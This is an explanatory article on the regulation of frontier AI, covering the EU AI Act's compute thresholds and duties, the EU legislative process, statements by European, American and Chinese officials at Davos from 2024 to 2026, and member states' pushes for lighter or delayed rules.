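# The EU, national governments and China: the dispute over common rules for frontier AI

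## What is frontier AI, and who can make rules for it?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies build these models, most of them in the United States and some in China, and people use them almost everywhere. Governments disagree about how far to regulate them, and there are no rules that the European Union, the United States and China all accept. The EU has a binding law, the AI Act of 2024. The United States has no comparable federal statute, and China has its own AI rules. In January 2024 a vice-president of the European Commission, the EU's executive, said at the World Economic Forum in Davos that Europe could never share a "common language" with China on AI. Much of the dispute is about what the rules should cover and who has the power to make them.

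### What counts as frontier AI

Which models count as frontier AI changes over time. A model that led the field in 2024 is well behind in 2026, although the model itself has not changed. This is awkward for lawmakers, who need a category clear enough for companies to tell whether they fall into it. The AI Act has no category called frontier AI.

The Act starts from a broader category, the general-purpose AI model. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, gives the legal definition as a model that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many different products. The definition leaves out models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. That exception could be important, because the leading companies hold models stronger than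 the ones they sell. But according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for such models, even purely internal use can count as placing a model on the market if that use is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU.

"Significant generality" is hard to measure, so the Commission also uses training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A model trained with more than 10^23 operations normally qualifies as general-purpose if it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Above 10^25 operations, the law presumes that a model matches the most advanced ones and carries "systemic risk", the EU's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. The developer can contest that presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold as having systemic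 risk, using criteria such as test results, the number of users and access to tools. "General-purpose AI model with systemic risk" is therefore the closest term in EU law to "frontier AI".

A common way to estimate how many operations it takes to train a model is to multiply its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) by the number of word fragments it is trained on, and then by six. By this rule of thumb, a model with one billion parameters trained on 17 trillion fragments takes about 10^23 operations, and one with 100 billion parameters trained on the same text takes about 10^25. If all eight billion people on Earth each did one sum per second without sleeping, they would take around 40 million years to do 10^25 operations.

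Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. That is less than ten times the EU's upper threshold. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) wrote in *backslashN's Shortform* that this was bad news for any international agreement that relies on monitoring large computing clusters, since smaller, unmonitored ones might soon be enough to train frontier models. Another commenter replied that "most" leaves room for the strongest models to have used more. Both points seem right. Compute is still useful to a regulator, who can measure it before the model is tested, but it tracks capability less well as training methods improve.

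Another candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan was responding to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of the US company OpenAI, that companies set common limits based partly on this measure. Pretraining loss reflects gains from better methods as well as from more computing power. But it doesn't reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to do things like write code and solve science problems, so two models with the same loss can differ a lot in what they can do.

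The distinction between closed and open-weight models matters throughout the dispute. A model's weights are the numerical values it has learned. Some companies keep the weights secret and sell access to the model over the internet. Others publish the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and modify the model. The developer of a closed model can cut off a user or withdraw the model altogether, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it. The AI Act relaxes some paperwork for free and open-source models with public weights, unless they pose systemic risk.

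### What the leading models do, and what worries governments

In December 2026 the strongest public models come from three US companies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. These models work for long stretches without supervision, often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and have settled mathematical problems that had been open for decades. More than 100 experts whom the EU's AI Office consulted described the pace in a report summarised in the European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026): about three years ago the best models still had trouble with simple tasks, and now they score so high that existing tests can barely tell how good they are. (The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The report does not state the Commission's official position.)

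Chinese developers are a few months behind American ones. The machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days that open-weight models took to match scores that closed models had reached earlier. On December 3 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. A Mozilla report put the gap for Chinese open-weight models at about four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Test scores are an imperfect guide to ability, and neither estimate covers unreleased models. If the estimates are roughly right, abilities that first appear in a closed American model appear three or four months later in a Chinese model that anyone can download, so rules that bind only American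 companies would not hold back those abilities for long.

Governments name three dangers most often. The most immediate is cyberattacks. The European Systemic Risk Board, an EU body that watches for threats to the financial system, has warned that frontier models may make attacks faster, larger and more sophisticated. Norway's central bank, Norges Bank, backed the warning. Its *The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) warns against frontier AI models* cites the models' ability to find and exploit weaknesses in operating systems and other software. The second danger is biological weapons. The fear is that a model could give a person with little training the help that an expert would. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary document that tells developers how to meet their duties under the AI Act, lists this as a risk to assess, together with chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. The third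 is that people lose control of a model, which the European Commission also counts among the systemic risks.

### How the EU makes law

A law like the AI Act has to pass through three EU institutions. The Commission writes the proposal and sends it to the European Parliament and the Council of the EU. EU citizens elect the members of Parliament. The Council, as the Belgian Foreign Ministry explains, consists of ministers from the governments of the 27 member states. Both can amend the text. The Council of the EU's *The ordinary legislative procedure* describes up to three rounds of this, called readings. The proposal becomes law if Parliament and the Council agree on an identical text in any reading, and fails if they don't.

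Within the Council, a working party of national experts goes through the technical points first, and the member states' ambassadors to the EU then take on the politically sensitive ones. No single government has a veto under this procedure. A text normally needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. A few large countries can therefore block a law together, or threaten to block it until they get changes.

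Most of the bargaining happens in trilogues, informal meetings between negotiators from Parliament, Council and Commission. The EU treaties do not mention them. *Understanding trilogue* (Del Monte, 2025), a briefing from Parliament's research service, describes how they work. The negotiators share a document with one column for each institution's position and a fourth for the compromise, which they fill in as they go. The rapporteur, a member of Parliament, leads for Parliament, and the country holding the Council's rotating presidency leads for the Council. Staff settle much of the technical detail in separate meetings.

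Parliament and Council must still formally approve the deal. Changing the text at that stage is difficult because a single amendment would send it back to negotiation. Between 2019 and 2024, the two institutions held 973 trilogue meetings and adopted 86 percent of proposals at first reading. The EU's Court of Justice has acknowledged that Parliament regards trilogues as decisive phases of law-making. A national government that wants weaker rules for frontier AI therefore has the best chance of getting them if it presses for them before the trilogues end.

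Most changes to the AI Act must go through the same procedure as the original law. A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus has already done so. Among other changes, it added a ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. A few changes don't require a new law, including adjustments to the compute threshold for systemic risk, which the Commission can make itself.

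### Governments inside the EU and outside it

The Commission argues about AI with France, Germany, the United States and China, but EU law binds only the French and German governments. They help write it and must follow it once it passes, even if they voted against it, and the Commission can take them to the Court of Justice if they break it. The US and Chinese governments have no vote in the Council, and the Commission can only negotiate with them.

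The EU does have power over American and Chinese companies, because any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market takes on duties under the AI Act, wherever its headquarters are. This gives the EU some influence with the US and Chinese governments, but the EU also depends on foreign models. In June 2026 the US government restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's most advanced models, and MLex's *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI* reported that the EU responded by asking for cooperation. The experts whom the AI Office consulted noted that frontier development happens largely outside the EU and that weaker models are an imperfect substitute. They counted the size of Europe's market and its regulatory strength among its bargaining assets.

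Norway is closely tied to the EU's single market but is not a member state, so its ministers have no vote in the Council. The AI Act is set to become Norwegian law as well, according to Havtil, the country's offshore safety regulator.

### What governments and companies can promise each other

No institution can legislate for the EU, the United States and China at once, so common rules would depend on commitments that each side chooses to make. These commitments vary widely in legal force.

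A treaty has the most legal force. Governments that ratify one are bound by it under international law. If a government breaks it, the others can demand that it stop and repair the damage. After a serious breach, they can suspend their own obligations or end the treaty. They can also go to an international court, but usually only if the accused government has accepted that court's authority. No police force enforces treaties, and many let a government withdraw after giving notice. A treaty on frontier AI would therefore depend heavily on verification, or ways to check that countries and companies are complying.

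Political declarations, such as the statements from international AI summits, are much easier to get because they do not legally bind the governments that sign them. A government that ignores its own declaration faces criticism, and perhaps less trust at the next negotiation, but no court will hear a complaint about it. These limited consequences are one reason rivals are willing to sign the same text.

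Experts in bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization usually write technical standards. A standard might describe how to test a model or how to manage its risks. On its own it is voluntary, so a company that departs from it breaks no law, though it may lose a certificate or a customer. Legislators can give a standard more weight. In the EU, a company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, while a company that does not follow it has to show compliance some other way. Jon Sandnes, who chairs the board of Standards Norway, advised companies to "build on standards from day one", because this makes the legal requirements easier to meet.

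The Code of Practice is also voluntary, although it is not a standard. Developers may sign it or comply with the Act in another adequate way. The Act itself is compulsory, and since August 2, 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that break the Act's rules on general-purpose models.

Company pledges are the weakest form of rule. The Commission's AI Pact, for example, invites companies to start meeting key obligations of the AI Act voluntarily. A company that breaks its pledge mostly risks embarrassment. In some countries, a consumer-protection authority might treat a broken public promise as deceptive, but the company can rewrite the promise.

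A voluntary standard that every large customer insists on may change how a company behaves more than a legally binding treaty that nobody can check.

### What Davos is

Davos is a Swiss ski resort and shorthand for the annual meeting that the World Economic Forum holds there each January. The Forum's *Our institutional framework* describes it as an independent, not-for-profit foundation, which dates from 1971 and has its headquarters in Geneva. It is not an intergovernmental body. Newsday (2026) called it a think tank and event organizer.

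Attendance is by invitation. *Davos 2026*, the Forum's own preview of the January 2026 meeting (Markovitz and Di Caro, 2026), put expected attendance at close to 3,000 people from over 130 countries. They were to include 400 senior political figures, nearly 65 of them heads of state and government, and almost 850 chief executives and chairs of large companies. Those listed included US President Donald Trump, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng, as well as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Arthur Mensch of the French AI developer Mistral. Few other events bring the people who regulate frontier AI together with so many of the people who build it.

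The Forum streams more than 200 sessions to the public, but much of the week's business takes place in private conversations and at side events that companies and governments organise. *What is Davos?* (Markovitz and Feingold, 2022) credits the meeting with a 1988 agreement that averted armed conflict between Greece and Türkiye. It also says that the Forum "does not dictate public policies". The Forum has no power to do so, and the meeting passes no laws and adopts no treaties. When a commissioner or a vice-premier speaks about AI at Davos, the audience learns what that government wants, or wants others to think it wants, but no other government has to act on the speech.

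## What have the European Commission and other governments said about AI rules at Davos?

Governments discussed AI rules at every Davos meeting from 2024 to 2026. The fullest discussion was on January 17, 2024, when officials from the European Commission, the White House and Singapore spoke on stage with the president of Microsoft for about 35 minutes. Negotiators had agreed on the AI Act a month earlier and were still refining the text. The "common language" remark comes from this session and has a narrower meaning in context than it does on its own.

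### The 2024 panel

Ian Bremmer, president of the consultancy Eurasia Group, chaired the session and asked the speakers to assess everyone's rules but their own. Věra Jourová, the Commission's vice-president for values and transparency, still talked mostly about Europe. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, she compared the AI Act with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which the Commission had thought might become a global standard. She said officials had explained the GDPR to the United States and many other countries rather than just waiting for them to copy it, and had tried to build a common standard without lecturing anyone. She thought much the same might happen with the AI Act, which "could serve as an inspiration".

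Jourová also attributed Europe's early move to a European "instinct" for the risks that technology poses to individual rights. In 2019 she saw no need to hurry, because the GDPR and cybersecurity laws already covered the main dangers. By 2021 the Commission considered an AI law inevitable and proposed one. After ChatGPT arrived, legislators added a chapter for the general-purpose models behind such products.

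Bremmer wondered how much leverage Europe had. Much of the EU's influence over technology comes from the Brussels effect, in which companies follow EU rules everywhere or other countries copy them, largely because the European market is so big. Bremmer pointed out that this wouldn't work for Bhutan, however clever its officials, and asked whether it would still work for Europe when companies elsewhere were building most of the leading AI. Jourová accepted that Europe was behind, and said the Commission had calculated that it should invest around €15 billion a year in public and private money. But she denied that the gap weakened the EU's ability to set standards, arguing that the EU had already set some. That shows the EU can write rules, but not that anyone else will adopt them.

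Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy under President Biden, hoped countries could share a foundation for AI while competing in how they used it. She argued that every country wants the core technology to be predictable, effective and safe, so governments could harmonise that much. Countries would still use AI for economic advantage and military power in ways that reflected their own values, and they would sometimes be at odds. Bremmer asked how anyone could draw that line when almost all AI is dual-use, with both civilian and military applications. Prabhakar replied that American export controls on AI (government limits on sending technology abroad) were narrow and covered only the leading-edge chips needed to build the most advanced models. That answer works for most AI but is less reassuring for frontier AI, because the controls target the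 most advanced models, for which common safety rules would matter most.

Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for communications and information, called the current period a "divergent phase". She said governments were still working out what the risks were, so their first frameworks didn't fit together well, and she expected it to take a while before they did. She said Singapore ultimately needed international rules, because it made no sense for such a small country to have rules for developers that applied only there. She thought some problems were ready for legislation, above all deepfakes, which are convincing fake images, video or audio of real people. But she considered tests of whether a company uses AI responsibly too immature to make compulsory, and said they might need many more years of voluntary guidelines and pilot projects.

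Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice-chair and president, saw more agreement between the EU and the US than most people assumed. The EU had started with the uses of AI and later turned to general-purpose models. The White House had started with the models, and Biden's executive order of October 2023 then extended to many other issues. Smith thought the pattern was beginning to "fit together".

Smith also described how the White House had obtained voluntary commitments from the companies. In May 2023 it called in four of them and asked each to draft what it was prepared to promise. Microsoft sent its draft about eight days later, and officials graded it "incomplete" and asked for more. Smith admired how fast this was and insisted that the companies had only provided input. His optimism should be discounted somewhat, because a company that sells the same products in most of the world has good reason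 to want similar rules everywhere.

### What Jourová said about China

No Chinese official sat on the panel. Teo said China had been quite open about its rules. She said developers there know that the government expects fairly little of them if they sell to businesses and a great deal if their models reach the public. Prabhakar found it encouraging that China had attended the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, and that Biden and Xi Jinping had announced talks on AI. Bremmer then asked Jourová how closely Europe was aligned with the American approach to China.

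Very closely, she answered, and set out an EU strategy that treats China as a partner, a competitor and a rival at once. China is a partner where the stakes are global, and she thought AI security might be such a case, so she had publicly supported Britain's decision to invite China to Bletchley. With China there, Europeans could ask where it was heading with AI and whether it would join a global platform to work on standards. China is a competitor in chips and some critical raw materials, where the EU was trying to become more resilient.

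She used AI rules as her example of the rivalry. When she was in China, she had read its guidelines and seen "a lot of similarities" with the G7's code of conduct for AI developers and the AI Act. But she said China wants to use AI to keep society under control. In the EU, she said, the main issue in the long trilogue on the AI Act had been how far to let governments go in using AI, especially in law enforcement, because the EU wanted to balance protecting individuals against national security. "So, here we cannot have a common language with China," she said. "And we will never have."

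"Here" refers to the state's power over individuals. Jourová didn't rule out an agreement with China on the safety of frontier models, and moments earlier she had said that Europe needed China at the table on AI security. The sentences leading up to the remark are all about governments using AI on their own people. Without them, it sounds like a refusal to negotiate about AI at all. The transcript comes from speech-recognition software, and the Forum warns that it may contain errors, but the narrow reading doesn't depend on one word.

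Bremmer replied that China might have the strongest interest in regulating AI, for the reasons Jourová had given. Smith drew a friendlier comparison between the AI Act and the Chinese measures, saying that the governments were asking the same questions but answering them differently, one in the voice of Aristotle and the other in the voice of Confucius. He also believed that some values were universal, since no government wants machines to start the next war and every country wants humans to stay in control. He and Jourová may both be right, because he was talking about what AI might do to humanity, while she was talking about how a government might use it.

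### What China and the United Nations asked for

Smith's point about human control had some support from Beijing. Premier Li Qiang had told the meeting the day before that people must control machines, not the reverse (Caixin Global, 2024). Li also wanted a red line in AI development that nobody may cross. According to AFP's *China premier says 'red line' needed in AI development*, he urged countries to work together on governing AI without "camp-based division or confrontation". These remarks were about as close as a Chinese leader came at Davos to the concerns of Western safety researchers. But regulators can only use a red line once governments agree where it is, and the principle that humans should be in charge doesn't determine that for any particular model.

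Li made these remarks in answer to questions from Klaus Schwab, the Forum's founder. In his prepared speech, Li (2024), in *Davos 2024*, mentioned AI only once, in a list of technologies that China was applying faster. He spent longer arguing that scientific advances should benefit all of humanity rather than be used to "restrict or contain" other countries. He named nobody, but the United States was already limiting exports of advanced chips to China. Prabhakar described these limits as a narrow security measure, but Li probably saw them as one of the barriers he wanted to remove.

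A year later, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang concentrated on poorer countries. In *Davos 2025* (Ding, 2025), he warned that the gaps in technology and AI between rich and poor countries were still widening, called for help to developing countries in building AI infrastructure, and asked for "equal rules for all countries" in international affairs. He too said more about risk when answering a question afterwards. According to the official summary, the Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai's *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (2025), he compared AI to driving on an expressway, where nobody feels safe pressing the accelerator without knowing that the brake works. He said that disorderly competition between countries would turn AI governance into a "gray rhino", a large danger in plain sight. He wanted the UN to play the central role in writing "strong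 and effective rules", and cited its experience with nuclear safety and biosecurity. He also said that China would not blindly follow other countries' practices, which leaves little room for adopting the AI Act.

Vice-Premier He Lifeng said much less about the subject in January 2026, in an address that was mostly about trade. He said that innovation brings both opportunities and risks, and that China was ready to work with all countries on challenges such as AI governance. He called China "a trading partner, not a rival", which is almost a direct reply to the EU's three labels, although he was speaking about the economy in general. He also complained that others often refuse to sell what China wants to buy, and that trade issues turn into "security hurdles". Over the three years, Chinese leaders repeatedly asked for inclusive cooperation and fewer restrictions on technology, but they offered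 no text that another government could have signed.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres shared the Chinese view that the UN should bring governments together on AI. In his *Special Address to the World Economic Forum* (United Nations, 2024), given on the same day as the panel, he put the "runaway development" of AI next to climate change as a possibly existential threat. He said the world had no effective strategy for either and blamed geopolitical divides, recalling that even Cold War rivals had arms control and nuclear hotlines. He wanted the UN to have "a central convening role" on AI, with governments working urgently with technology companies to manage the risks of current development and monitor future harms. The United Nations (2025) reported that he again named unregulated AI and climate change as the two existential dangers in 2025, and criticised the lack of cooperation in an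 "increasingly rudderless world".

### The United States after Biden

The American position changed more than anyone else's. In 2024, Prabhakar described sound AI rules as the foundation for a country's larger ambitions. On January 23, 2025, three days after returning to office, Trump told the meeting by video link that his administration had begun the largest deregulation campaign in history (Trump, 2025, *Remarks to the World Economic Forum and a Question-and-Answer Session*). The campaign wasn't specific to AI, but he also promised to make the United States "the world capital of artificial intelligence and crypto" (Good Morning America, 2025) and offered companies low taxes and fewer rules if they made their products in America.

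Before the Davos meeting in January 2026, Michael Kratsios, Trump's top science and technology adviser, told reporters that he would keep advising other countries' technology ministers against "overburdening regulations, like the EU AI Act", according to NBC News' *White House tech chief slams EU AI Act*. He was also promoting a programme to boost exports of American AI. The Act's broadest duties fall on companies like OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, as NBC News pointed out, so the rules he criticised apply to some of the products he wanted other countries to buy.

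Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, made one of the clearer calls for common rules at Davos in 2026. He asked for shared international safety standards, according to Digital Watch's *Davos 2026 reveals competing visions for AI* (2026). He also judged Chinese technology to be only months behind American technology, according to Bloomberg's *Tech Chiefs at Davos Highlight AI's Power as a Geopolitical Tool* (2026). If he is right, shared standards would need to include Chinese developers. Dario Amodei of Anthropic compared AI chips to nuclear weapons at the same meeting. That comparison fits export controls more naturally than shared standards, although governments have also signed treaties about nuclear weapons.

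The Forum held a session called *AI Power Play, No Referees*, with ministers from India and Saudi Arabia, the head of the International Monetary Fund, and Smith again. Despite the title, the discussion was mostly about jobs, data centres and access to AI, according to the summary in *Live from Davos 2026* (Markovitz, Letzing and colleagues, 2026). Smith said that 25 percent of people in the global North used generative AI, compared with only 14 percent in the global South, and that the gap was growing. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, argued that building a large model doesn't in itself make a country powerful, and that the returns come from using the cheapest system that does the job. A government that thinks this way may see rules for the most advanced models as less urgent than getting useful AI to its own people.

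Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had a more general proposal for countries caught between the great powers. He said the old rules-based order no longer worked for countries like Canada, so they should build coalitions "issue by issue" with partners who have enough in common to act. Markovitz and colleagues summarised the speech as being about the world order rather than AI, but it is a fair description of what Canada was trying to do on frontier AI by the end of the year.

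### Did the Commission change its message?

Commission President Ursula von der Leyen spoke at all three meetings, so her speeches are the best way to check whether the Commission shifted its focus from setting global standards towards competitiveness.

In January 2024, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called the AI Act the first law of its kind anywhere in the world (*Special Address by President von der Leyen at the World Economic Forum*, von der Leyen, 2024). She argued that by concentrating on high-risk uses, such as real-time biometric identification (recognising people on the spot by their faces or other physical features), the Act would build trust and so free companies to innovate everywhere else. But she spent longer on growth than on the law. She praised Europe's nearly 200,000 software engineers with AI experience, promised start-ups access to public supercomputers,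 and said that Europe had to "up its game".

The World Economic Forum's *European Commission President Outlines Vision for Collaboration in Face of Polarization* (2024) quotes the Commission president as saying that Europe "is leading the way on responsible AI". The Commission's official text makes a more modest claim, that Europe "must" show the way.

A year later, von der Leyen (2025) did not mention the AI Act in her speech, *Davos 2025*. She announced a five-year plan called the Competitiveness Compass and promised to cut red tape. She devoted little time to AI. Early on she listed it among the technologies over which the major economies were racing each other. Later she said that on challenges like managing AI's risks "we are not in a race against each other", only against time, and offered to work with any country that shared Europe's interests. These statements can both be true, but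 a government that believes it is racing others to develop AI will be slow to work with them on its risks.

Von der Leyen again did not mention the Act in her *Special Address by President von der Leyen at the World Economic Forum* on January 20, 2026 (von der Leyen, 2026). She built the speech around "European independence" and presented AI as something to invest in, through large computing centres called AI factories and gigafactories, an "AI first" principle, and defence start-ups that use AI on the battlefield. She wanted regulation to be "conducive and predictable". Her silence about the Act may not mean much, because she had to spend much of the speech on the dispute over Greenland, in which Trump was threatening tariffs.

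Her colleague Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, did defend the AI Act that week as an advantage for business. She told the Reuters journalist Dastin that Europe offered investors the rule of law, long-term certainty and "a reliable partner", and that the Commission was making things "faster, easier and simpler" for companies. She also argued that one EU law was better than a hundred American ones, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter's *One Law or a Hundred?* (2026). Without a federal law, companies in the United States face rules that differ by state. Magnus Brunner, the commissioner for internal affairs, made the same case in April, contrasting a single AI Act for 450 million people with state-by-state rules for 340 million Americans, according to Axios' *Inside Europe's AI playbook* (2026).

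This argument is reasonable but has two weaknesses. First, von der Leyen had said almost the opposite about business law two days before Virkkunen's interview. She said companies in Europe face a new set of rules each time they enter another member state, while the United States and China are uniform markets. So Europe can have one AI law and still be a complicated place to run an AI company. Second, certainty depends on the rules arriving on time and not changing. Less than two weeks after the interview, the Commission missed its deadline for guidelines on which AI systems count as high-risk, and governments were already arguing over delays to the Act.

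Alain Berset heads the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. Berset (2026), in *Towards effective AI governance*, told a lunch event in Davos that a year earlier most people had seen Europe as leading the race to regulate AI and the United States and China as leading the race to build it. Since then, he said, "the ground has shifted". People were questioning how Europe should apply its AI rules, and some who had helped shape those rules faced sanctions. He feared a "race to the bottom", in which governments compete by lowering their standards, though he didn't think regulation was collapsing. He recommended his organisation's AI treaty, which almost twenty states and the EU had signed by then.

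Bieker and Nolan (2026) were harsher in *European AI FOMO*, arguing that the Commission had made an "extraordinary shift" within twelve months. They said it had moved away from the Brussels effect and from putting fundamental rights at the centre of digital policy, largely out of fear of missing out on AI.

The Davos record supports a milder version of this. The Commission was already interested in competitiveness in 2024, when the subject took up most of von der Leyen's remarks on AI. Even Jourová, on a panel about regulation, brought up investment without being asked. But the ambition to set an example for the world faded. In 2024 Jourová hoped other governments would take inspiration from the AI Act, and by 2026 Virkkunen was recommending it to investors. The Commission was still enforcing its digital rules, however. In the same Reuters interview, Virkkunen said officials were checking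 whether changes to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company X, complied with EU rules after it had produced sexualised images of people without their consent.

Virkkunen returned to the subject of common rules later in 2026, though not at Davos. While the Trump administration was urging other countries at a G20 meeting in September to avoid Europe's approach, she said that the EU and the United States often end up addressing the same safety concerns, with American safeguards coming through state laws and court cases, Axios (2026) reported. Smith had made a similar point on the 2024 panel, and it is a smaller claim than the Brussels effect because it doesn't require anyone to copy Europe.

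## Why have the EU's own member states resisted strict rules for frontier AI?

The governments that resisted did so mostly for economic reasons. In 2023 France and Germany each had a start-up that hoped to compete with the American AI companies, and both governments feared that strict rules for frontier AI would hold it back. By 2025 a larger group of governments was arguing that companies could not follow rules whose technical standards did not exist yet. This complaint concerned other parts of the AI Act, so the delays that governments won in 2026 barely affected the rules for the most capable models.

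### The dispute of November 2023

The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated the uses of AI. In June 2023 Parliament voted to add binding duties for the developers of foundation models, then the usual name for general-purpose models. These duties would have applied however customers used the models.

France, Germany and Italy objected in November, when the trilogues were nearly over. They circulated a non-paper, an unofficial document setting out their position. Euractiv (2023), which had seen it, reported that they wanted codes of conduct, initially without sanctions, rather than prescriptive obligations. The governments called this "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", according to Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023).

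According to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*, developers of any size could choose whether to sign a code, which would bind those that did. They would also have to write model cards, documents that give details about a model. It is hard to see how the code was mandatory if a company could decline to sign it.

France, Germany and Italy argued that the AI Act should regulate applications of AI because the risks lie in how the technology is used, not in the technology itself. They also opposed "untested norms", according to The Paypers' *France, Germany and Italy agree on AI regulation*. Their argument about risk works well for products such as software that sorts job applications, where the harm depends on how an employer uses it, but less well for frontier models. If a model can find weaknesses in other people's software, every product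 built on it may inherit that ability, and a small company building such a product can't inspect how the developer trained the model.

The start-ups were Mistral, founded in Paris that spring, and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg. Both developed foundation models and pressed their governments for lighter rules. AI experts wrote to the German government in late November, objecting that the plan had no outside check on whether companies kept their promises.

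Parliament's negotiators refused to give up binding duties, and talks on the subject stalled for a time. The Commission then suggested a compromise with light duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for the most powerful, with codes to fill in the details. The three governments had a lot of bargaining power. They represented about 47 percent of the EU's population, more than enough to block a law in the Council, and needed only one more government to reach the four-country minimum for a blocking group.

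The deal in December 2023 followed the two-tier design. The three governments lost on the main point, because the duties were binding and came with fines. But they got a code of practice, and the upper tier started at 10^25 operations of training compute. Very few models had reached that level, and as far as anyone knew, none of them was European.

### What a frontier developer has to do

All providers of general-purpose models must document certain information about their models and give it to the authorities and to companies that build on those models. They must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

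A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. If the developer contests the presumption of systemic risk, it bears the burden of proof. The Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, can also alert the AI Office to a risky model. An alert needs a simple majority of the panel and can lead the Commission to put the model in the upper tier, as the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains.

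The developer of a model with systemic risk then has four more duties:

- evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find its weaknesses
- assess and reduce the systemic risks
- report serious incidents to the AI Office
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against cyberattacks

The Commission can fine a company that breaks these rules up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. For a company with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, which could be a very large share of a start-up's income. The Commission has to keep any fine proportionate.

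The Act is less strict than these fines may suggest. Developers can train and release a frontier model without a licence, and the Act does not forbid any level of ability in itself. Developers assess the risks themselves, and the AI Office can check the assessment, demand changes or, in an extreme case, take the model off the market.

### The Code of Practice

The phrase "assess and reduce the systemic risks" is vague, so the Code of Practice describes how to do it. Independent experts drafted the Code after consulting companies, researchers and civil society groups, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk. A company that signs that chapter agrees to write down how it will identify risks, what level of risk it considers unacceptable, and what it will do as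 a model gets close to that level.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). X signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code went further than the Act.

X accepted the Code's safety chapter, the chapter that matters most for frontier AI. The Code therefore gives the Commission and most of the leading Western developers a shared starting point, even though they disagree about copyright.

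Companies choose whether to sign a code that they helped to shape, which resembles in form what France, Germany and Italy asked for in 2023. Unlike under their proposal, a company that doesn't sign must still meet its duties under the Act. A 2026 amendment requires the Commission to assess whether codes of practice cover those duties and to publish its conclusions.

### The Digital Omnibus

The next dispute was about timing. In July 2025, 46 executives from companies including Airbus, ASML, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral asked the Commission for a two-year pause, according to The Sun Malaysia's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules*. They wanted it to cover general-purpose models and "high-risk" AI, the Act's term for uses that could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights, such as scoring exams, sorting job applications or deciding who gets a loan. The rules for general-purpose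 models still took effect that August.

National governments concentrated on the high-risk rules. Sweden and Czechia had for months wanted a later date for these rules, and Germany had called for the EU to "stop the clock", according to the CADE Project's *France joins Germany in calling for a one-year pause*. On November 18, 2025, at a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin, the French digital minister said that France and Germany both supported a 12-month delay (Brandstätter, 2025, *12-month delay for EU AI Act's high-risk regime*). President Emmanuel Macron told the same summit that "we need to innovate before we regulate" (DW, 2025). The Commission proposed its amendments the next day.

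The result was the AI Omnibus, formally the Digital Omnibus on AI. It became law on July 27, 2026, six days before the main high-risk rules would have started to apply.

| Rules | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2, 2026 | unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
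| High-risk AI built into regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI content, for systems already on sale | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |

The EU's Digital Omnibus delayed the rules for AI in hiring, credit and similar uses by 16 months, more than France and Germany had asked for in Berlin. It did not delay the rules for frontier models. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warned companies against treating the Omnibus as a broad pause.

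The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the official case for delay in its recitals, the opening paragraphs where EU legislators explain their reasons. According to the recitals, the technical standards, the national authorities and the bodies that would check products were all late, which made compliance more burdensome than legislators had expected. This is a fair point, since a company that makes exam-scoring software would have had to meet the legal requirements without the standards that were supposed to tell it how.

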